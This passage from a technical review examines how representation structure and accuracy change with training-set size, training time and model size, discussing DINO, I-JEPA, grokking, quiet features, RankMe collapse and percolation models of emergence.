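- Kuleshov (2026), in *Reducing Data for Vision Foundation Models*, used MoCo, which pulls the representations of two versions of an image together and pushes other images away.

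Each student then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its output vectors, using labelled images from other datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and VTAB is a set of 19 small classification tasks.

| Objective | Seeds | Test | Untrained network | 1,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 4 | CIFAR-10 | 37.5% | 32.9% | 62.5% |
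| DINO | 3 | CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 79.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 2 | CIFAR-10 | – | 59.6% | 69.5% |
| DINO | 3 | VTAB | 24.4% | 24.1% | 42.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 3 | VTAB | 24.4% | 33.7% | 39.2% |
| MoCo | 3 | VTAB | 21.4% | 33.3% | about 42% |

The last MoCo figure is an estimate from Kuleshov's average gain of 1.33 percentage points per doubling. MoCo, Barlow Twins and the masked autoencoder all improved steadily. Barlow Twins never gained more than 1.2 points from one training-set size to the next.

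DINO and I-JEPA started flat. Training DINO on 1,000 images gave no measurable benefit over leaving the network untrained, but going from 16,000 to 32,000 images added 10 points on CIFAR-10. The steepest curve came from a larger network that Plotnikov trained with I-JEPA:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.3% |
| 2,000 | 32.4% |
| 4,000 | 42.8% |
| 8,000 | 54.5% |
| 16,000 | 58.8% |
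| 32,000 | 62.6% |
| 64,000 | 67.0% |
| 100,000 | 69.3% |

Of the network's 37 points of improvement, 22 came as the training set grew from 2,000 to 8,000 images. This is the closest any of the five projects came to a jump, but the change was much more gradual than in modular addition. Plotnikov doesn't report the spread between seeds for this network.

### How the training budget shapes the image curves

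The flat starts may come partly from short training. The I-JEPA runs lasted 300 epochs and the DINO runs 200, whatever the size of the training set. With 1,000 images, this is fewer than 1,000 weight updates. Barlow Twins trained for up to 4,000 updates on the same number of images, and MoCo, which trained until it stopped improving, for about 39,000. Both methods did much better than an untrained network. The objectives also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

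Margulis's DINO runs on 32,000 images give more direct evidence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.5% after the standard 200 epochs and 73.2% after 600. Removing the small crops from the training objective also raised the 200-epoch result, to 70.1% in a single run. Where the curve is steep therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the number of images.

To test whether networks trained on smaller datasets just needed more updates, Plotnikov gave the runs on 16,000 and 32,000 images as many updates as the run on 100,000. Their accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points because the networks got worse with prolonged training. The control doesn't cover sizes below 16,000, where the curve is steepest.

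The training budget also affects the upper end of the curves. One variant of I-JEPA, trained on all 100,000 images, peaked at 65.0% accuracy after 100 epochs and fell to 61.2% by epoch 300, so measuring only the final network made the curve level off too early. Terziev's runs on more than 16,000 images reached their limit of 100,000 updates before accuracy stopped rising, so the masked autoencoder's curve may also be too flat at the top.

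### Class separation in the image experiments

These learning curves plot the accuracy of linear probes, so they show that linear separability mostly improves gradually as the number of images grows. But probe accuracy is the only measure of both performance and separability here, so the curves can't show whether one changes before the other.

Olerinskiy also measured effective rank, though only at two training-set sizes. With 1,000 images, it rose throughout training to about 106 out of a possible 192. With 8,000 images and the same learning rate, it ended at 94. Effective rank was therefore lower with the larger set, but average VTAB accuracy was 1.7 points higher. One run at each size is too few to establish a trend.

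Effective rank was also a poor guide to accuracy in other comparisons. In the run on 1,000 images, validation accuracy peaked near epoch 580 and then fell by about 15% of its peak value, while effective rank kept rising. Among the learning rates that Olerinskiy tried on 8,000 images, the one that produced the highest effective rank, 100, gave 14.7% accuracy, while another that produced a rank of 81 gave 15.8%.

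A limited literature search found no experiment that plots accuracy and class separation as separate curves against training-set size for a Transformer trained from scratch on natural text or images. The BERT-Small experiment comes close for text, but it measures attention to grammatical relations instead of class separation. For images, Hui and colleagues measured the variance ratio in networks without attention. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts sudden changes in class separation from one epoch to the next in convolutional networks, but doesn't test vision Transformers. More of these changes were associated with lower final accuracy on two image datasets.

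Margulis has released the trained DINO networks, which could help fill this gap. Anyone could compute the variance ratio in every layer on a fixed set of test images and compare its rise or fall with the accuracy curve, without retraining the networks.

### Why natural data gives smoother curves

Many words in a film review each help a little to show whether it is positive or negative, whereas knowing one of the two numbers in modular addition gives no information about the answer. Zhu and colleagues' IMDB networks reached 67% accuracy with little data, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

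These clues also become usable at different training-set sizes. Suppose that 60% of the reviews containing a certain word are positive. By the usual rule of two standard errors, it takes about 100 reviews with that word to distinguish 60% from 50%. That requires a training set of about 1,000 reviews if the word occurs in one review in ten, or 10,000 if it occurs in one in a hundred. Accuracy can therefore rise gradually over a wide range of sizes. Removing the most informative words from the reviews and repeating the sweep would test whether the curve becomes steeper without them.

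As in the hierarchical model, a smooth average loss can hide many skills, each learned at a separate threshold. Suppose a language model suddenly learns a skill that lowers the loss from 4 to 1 on one token in a thousand. The average loss falls by only 0.003. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the data lowers a loss of 3 by about 0.19, so the jump would be invisible in the overall curve.

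Splitting the average into parts can reveal such jumps only if the parts are narrow enough. Olerinskiy divided VTAB into three groups. Between 1,000 and 100,000 images, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 31.9% on natural photographs, from 67.9% to 71.2% on medical and satellite images, and from 27.2% to 29.6% on counting and geometry. Accuracy did not jump in any group, but each group still averages at least four tasks. The specialised attention heads in BERT-Small are better evidence that one skill can appear abruptly in natural text, although the model's overall loss also changed abruptly.

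**Label noise.** Random errors in the labels can turn a sharp finish into a gradual decline. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a linear model that learns d weights from noisy answers. If the answers were exact, d independent examples would determine all the weights, and the error would reach zero at N = d. With noise, the error for N much larger than d is approximately

error ∝ σ² · d / N,

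where σ² is the average variance of the noise. Doubling the data then halves the error but never removes it. Noise doesn't smooth the whole curve, however. Near N = d, the model's error has a peak, because small errors in the labels can cause large errors in the weights.

This mechanism probably affects some natural datasets, but its importance in the experiments on reviews and photographs is unknown. Zhu and colleagues didn't vary the amount of label noise, and the Delft networks learned their representations without labels. Training on modular addition with different amounts of label noise would show whether the noise widens an otherwise sharp jump.

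**Pretraining.** Pretraining can't explain the smooth curves for IMDB, Yelp or Tiny ImageNet, because all those networks started from random weights. It could explain smooth curves in experiments that adapt an existing model to a new task. If pretraining has already produced features that separate the classes, varying the number of labelled examples can't show whether those features needed a threshold amount of pretraining data to form. Levi's model is an extreme case, in which the features are fixed and only the final linear layer learns from the new examples.

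## Training time and model size: whether the inner change comes first

Tracking representations over training time takes much less compute than tracking them across training-set sizes, because one run can supply hundreds of checkpoints, while each training-set size needs a new network. Most of the evidence about whether structure forms before performance improves therefore comes from training curves, and some of it covers several model sizes.

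### Hidden progress on a plateau

Nanda and colleagues gave an early example of internal change coming first, in a network that grokked modular addition. They worked out the trigonometric method the trained network used, then measured how far earlier checkpoints had moved towards it. These "progress measures" improved while test accuracy was still low, so the sudden gain came late in a gradual internal change. But researchers can build such measures only for tasks whose solution they already understand.

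*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports hidden progress in networks that received new examples at every training step. In the main task, a network with one layer and one linear attention head receives 16 numbers. It has to output the first, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17, so 3, 5, 16 would become 3, 8, 4.

The Transformer soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss then barely changed for about 100 steps before falling steeply. Early in this plateau, about 80% of its outputs matched the one that followed. The hidden vectors at different output positions were also nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

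A large component shared by all the vectors could produce cosines this high even if the positions remained distinguishable, as with the uncentred cosine gap. The vectors grew quickly after the attention step, which would fit this explanation.

Attention improved more gradually than the loss. The share of attention weight on the correct inputs rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, and much of the early rise came during the plateau. To test whether attention was holding the network back, Gopalani and Hu changed it directly:

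- Multiplying the correct attention weights by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner and kept the peak cosine to about 0.6.
- Multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau.
- Fixing the embeddings and attention weights at their final values, and training only the later layers, removed most of the plateau.
- Fixing the MLP or the embeddings at their final values, without the attention weights, left a long plateau.

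These interventions are good evidence that slow learning of attention caused the delay. In modular addition, however, copying the embeddings alone sped up learning. So the part of a network that slows learning evidently depends on the task.

Parallel hidden vectors also appear early in the training of language models. In Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training, the average cosine rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo 2 7B, another open model, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu didn't link these changes to any particular ability, so the results show only that the pattern isn't confined to small networks.

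### Features that do not yet lower the loss

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained 18,544 Transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search, and looked inside them for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. On six tasks, the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased, then dropped rapidly.

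Linear probes could read some intermediate results before the drop. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features". In binary addition, one of them is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to 2 or more.

A network can represent the carry without getting better at addition. Each digit of the answer depends on the two input bits and the carry in the same way that a cell under Rule 150 depends on its three inputs, so having only two of the three doesn't help predict the digit. Naidu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the flat loss, which is that learning some of the pieces doesn't help until the network can combine them all.

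One test of whether networks use the carry was to remove the direction the probe had found. Compared with removing a random direction, this lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points on 16-bit addition, 50 on 32-bit and 75 on 64-bit. Removing the next bit of the first number gave erratic results, with no effect on 16-bit addition, a 93-point drop on 32-bit and a 6-point drop on 64-bit.

Drops that large can occur only in a network that already solves the task. They show that the finished network needs the carry, but not that it uses the representation that formed earlier. For many quiet features, the probes became less accurate again after the loss fell, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to a different representation.

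Probes could read the carry first in the early part of the answer, while the task loss covers the whole answer, so their timing needs to be compared at the same digit. That would show how long the network had the carry without using it.

This experiment is more relevant to training-set size than most work on training time. The main probe curves compare separate networks of the same size, trained with different amounts of computation. No network sees an example twice, so more computation means more distinct examples. Networks trained on too few examples to improve at the task already had some of the required features, so here the inner change came first. Loss also dropped sharply when the team fixed the model size and increased the number of examples. But the amount of training grew with the number of examples, so either could have produced the features.

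### Collapse and recovery across model sizes

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, reports that representations change before performance does on hard tasks, and at about the same time on easy ones. The experiment used six Transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once, from copying digits to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

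The main measure was the last layer's RankMe, a version of effective rank. It fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task and at every model size, then recovered. The networks learned to copy, reverse, compare and sort during this period or soon after it. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication mostly took thousands of steps, and the fall in RankMe always came before the networks learned them.

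The collapse does come before the network learns the task, but this is weak evidence that it prepares the network for that particular task, because it happens at the start of training on every task and so precedes anything learned later. Among the hard tasks, RankMe did not predict which one the network would learn first.

The Pythia models show the same problem. On a logical deduction test, RankMe reached its lowest point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. Billa describes this as a lead of about 49,000 steps. But RankMe also collapsed at step 32 in the 410-million-parameter model, whose score peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

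The size of the lead also depends on how performance is scored. The probability given to the correct answer passed its halfway level 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%. The smallest network learned the middle level of modular arithmetic at step 6,500. If the same ratio applies there, its probability score passed its halfway level between steps 430 and 2,200, during the collapse or soon after it.

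Billa also trained probes to read the correct answer from the last layer at the checkpoint just before the network learned each task. On two-digit addition, the smallest network got 43% of whole answers right, while the probe got 75% of individual tokens right. If errors were independent, 75% per token would give 56% of two-digit answers and 42% of three-digit answers, so this difference in scoring may explain most of the gap. On copying five digits, the network got no whole answers right, while the probe got 81% of tokens right. By the same calculation, 81% per token would give about 35% of whole answers, so the difference in scoring can't explain this result.

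Layers near the output collapsed the most in all 32 combinations of task and model size that Billa compared. This is evidence against the simple idea that early layers reorganise first and later layers build on them. Billa suggests that the output layers adapt first because they are closest to where the loss is computed.

### Changes that arrive together

In some experiments, the inner change does not come before the improvement in performance. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small Transformer to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) had found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve in its hidden space, with nearby counts at nearby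 points.

In Chaudhari's network, a similar curve formed just as the network began to predict accurately. Removing the part of the hidden space that holds the count had no effect early in training, but it increased the loss more and more as the curve took shape. Repeating the removal throughout training gives better evidence about timing than removing a feature only from the finished network, because it also shows when the network starts to rely on the structure.

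Grokking can also coincide with a change in class separation. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer feed-forward network on handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size. After the network had fitted its training images, the average position of new images had already moved towards the correct class, but they were so spread out that many fell on the wrong side of the boundary. By step 100,000, each class of training images had nearly shrunk to a point, the new images were less spread out, and test accuracy had reached 88%.

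The spread inside the training classes fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted the training set. This held for every strength of weight decay they tried, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Their theory gives two time scales, one for fitting the training set and one for the classes to contract:

fitting ∝ (1/η) · log(1/ε₁), contraction ∝ (1/(λη)) · log(1/ε₂),

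where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the target levels for the loss and the spread. With λ = 0.01 and similar targets, contraction would take about 100 times as long as fitting. The proof covers feed-forward networks that meet particular conditions on their shape and starting weights.

Because training accuracy was already 100%, the spread of the training images isn't just test accuracy in another form. But weight decay could separately cause both the contraction and the better accuracy. Ting Han and colleagues dispute the importance of this contraction in their 2025 paper, *Flatness is necessary, neural collapse is not*.

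In *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) also report a coordinated change. They trained Transformers with one to three layers on 25,000 artificial sentences, which they generated with labelled grammar and meaning. They place the transition at the step where two curves cross, one falling and one rising. One measures how sharply the loss bends around the current weights, and the other the number of dimensions that the hidden vectors occupy. In the largest network, the curves crossed near step 5,000, at about the same time as probe readings for semantic roles shifted between layers.

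The crossing is a poor marker because the two curves have different units. Doubling the scale of one would move the crossing without changing anything in the network. The accuracy of the networks' outputs on semantic roles rose quickly and levelled off early, while the hidden representations kept changing long afterwards. In this experiment, at least part of the internal change therefore came after the improvement in performance.

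### More jumps in separation, lower accuracy

The convolutional networks mentioned earlier all started from weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) found that networks with more jumps in class separation tended to have lower final test accuracy. The correlation between the number of jumps and accuracy was −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

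The correlations mostly reflect differences between architectures:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Average number of jumps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.7 | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.7 | 79.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 8.7 | 74.0% |

Among networks with the same architecture, the correlation was 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and neither differed reliably from zero. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to expect a run with more jumps to do worse than another run of the same network.

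The definition of a jump is also loose, since separation in any one layer only has to change by more than 5% of its starting value between checks. Jithendrakumar checked every five epochs in 50-epoch runs, which allows about ten comparisons. The deepest network passed the 5% limit in nearly all of them, so its separation may have changed steadily rather than in jumps.

### Abilities that appear at random times

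An ability can emerge across model sizes because models learn it at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

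Models of the same size learned at very different times, but larger ones learned earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* had found a matching pattern at the end of training, when models of the same size often either solve a task or fail completely, and the share that succeeds rises with size.

A sudden jump in performance as models get larger can depend on when training stops. The Pythia models were trained for 143,000 steps. If a small model typically needed 160,000 steps to learn a task, most seeds of that model would seem to lack the ability, while a slightly larger model that typically needed 120,000 steps would usually have it.

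Within a training run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. Probability is a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the jump. Over the same interval, some attention heads that had spread their attention almost equally over all tokens began to focus on specific ones, such as the previous token or the one to copy.

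Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns caused the jump. They recorded the attention patterns of selected heads at the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. The earlier network could evidently already use the relevant information once attention moved it to the right place.

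The patch made the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, so it doesn't show how much earlier the rest of the network was ready. The team also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt used to measure the gain. Testing those heads on new prompts, and on checkpoints from much earlier in the run, would give stronger evidence.

In artificial tasks, the team could choose the correct attention pattern in advance. In one task, each of 16 output bits depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in steps as the network learned individual output bits. One drop that the team examined closely coincided with two attention heads starting to attend to the correct inputs. When the team biased attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

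In a second task, based on cellular automata, the correct pattern was always a small group of neighbouring cells. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells per row the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the correct attention bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length.

Networks with more attention heads learned faster, perhaps because each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern. If that chance were 5% within a given time, the chance that at least one head learns the pattern would be 34% with eight heads and 81% with 32. This could help explain why larger models, which usually have more heads, learn such tasks earlier and more reliably.

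A network's performance can jump even when its parts change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads. Their contributions added up, and only the combined effect on performance was abrupt. A search for one component that changes at the same moment as accuracy could therefore find nothing, even if the heads together caused the jump.

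### Several abilities appearing at once

Some jumps may come from learning a structure that many tasks share. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) call an ability emergent if performance improves abruptly, several tasks improve together, and the improvement coincides with the network learning some structure in the data that those tasks need.

Researchers trained Transformers on an artificial language with a grammar and "type constraints", rules about which descriptions and actions fit which things. For example, a person can walk but a telephone can't. As the networks saw more sentences, their performance on several narrower tasks began to rise suddenly once they had learned the grammar and the constraints.

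To explain the timing, Lubana and colleagues compare learning the constraints to percolation, the process by which separate clusters join into one large one. Each thing and each property is a point, and a line connects two points if they appeared together in training. At first the lines form many small clusters. Beyond a certain number of lines, one cluster suddenly contains a sizeable share of all the points.

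In the simplest random case, suppose there are E lines between n things and m properties. Following a line from a thing to one of its properties leads on to about E/m other things, and each of those has about E/n other properties. A cluster keeps growing if the product of these two numbers is more than 1, so the threshold is

E = √(n·m).

With 900 things and 400 properties, the threshold is 600 lines, or 0.17% of the 360,000 possible pairs. Quadrupling the number of things would double the threshold. Full coverage in Chang and colleagues' task required connecting nearly every point, which has a higher threshold.

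The percolation model predicted how the point of emergence would shift when Lubana and colleagues changed the structure of the data, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to one jump. However, the model describes the data, so it doesn't show that similar clusters formed in the network's hidden vectors. The networks were also rarely trained on the same sentence twice, so the number of distinct examples and the amount of training increased together.

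### From checkpoints to training-set sizes

A run on a small dataset differs from an early checkpoint of a run on a large one. In a run that uses new examples at every step, an early checkpoint has usually seen each example only once and may still do badly on all of them. A network trained for a long time on a small dataset has seen the same examples many times and may have memorised them. More training can take the early checkpoint past the plateau, but the network trained on the small dataset may have settled on a different solution. In an extreme case, Varma and colleagues took a network that had already generalised and removed most of its training data, and the network went back to memorising.

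The length of a plateau can't be converted directly into a critical dataset size. Gopalani and Hu's network received 256 sequences per step, so it had seen 38,400 by step 150, near the end of the plateau. A network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 sequences might also learn the task, or it might memorise the sequences instead. Finding out would require separate runs on fixed datasets.

Some of the jumps over training time don't involve generalisation to new examples. The middle level of Billa's modular arithmetic task has only about 310 possible questions. By step 6,500, when the smallest network learned this level, it had seen each question more than 50 times on average. The test questions came from the same small set, so the network could have passed by memorising the answers.

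In some tasks, though, networks trained on less data do resemble earlier stages of a longer run, as Yüksel and colleagues' attention stages and BERT-Small's grammar score showed. Too little data can evidently stop a network at a stage it would pass through with more data. This has to be checked for each task, because memorisation can instead lead the network to a state outside those stages.

The interventions on attention could be used to test what sets a data threshold. An experimenter could train networks on fixed datasets of many sizes, with the same number of updates for each, and bias attention towards the correct inputs in half of the runs. If the biased networks generalised with fewer examples, the difficulty of finding the attention pattern would explain part of the threshold. If they only learned faster, that difficulty would affect training time but not the threshold.

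The same design, with equal numbers of updates, could test whether Naidu and colleagues' quiet features come from more distinct examples or from extra training. If probes could read the carry only in networks trained on larger datasets, the feature would depend on having enough distinct examples. If they could read it at every dataset size, the extra training would be the more likely cause.
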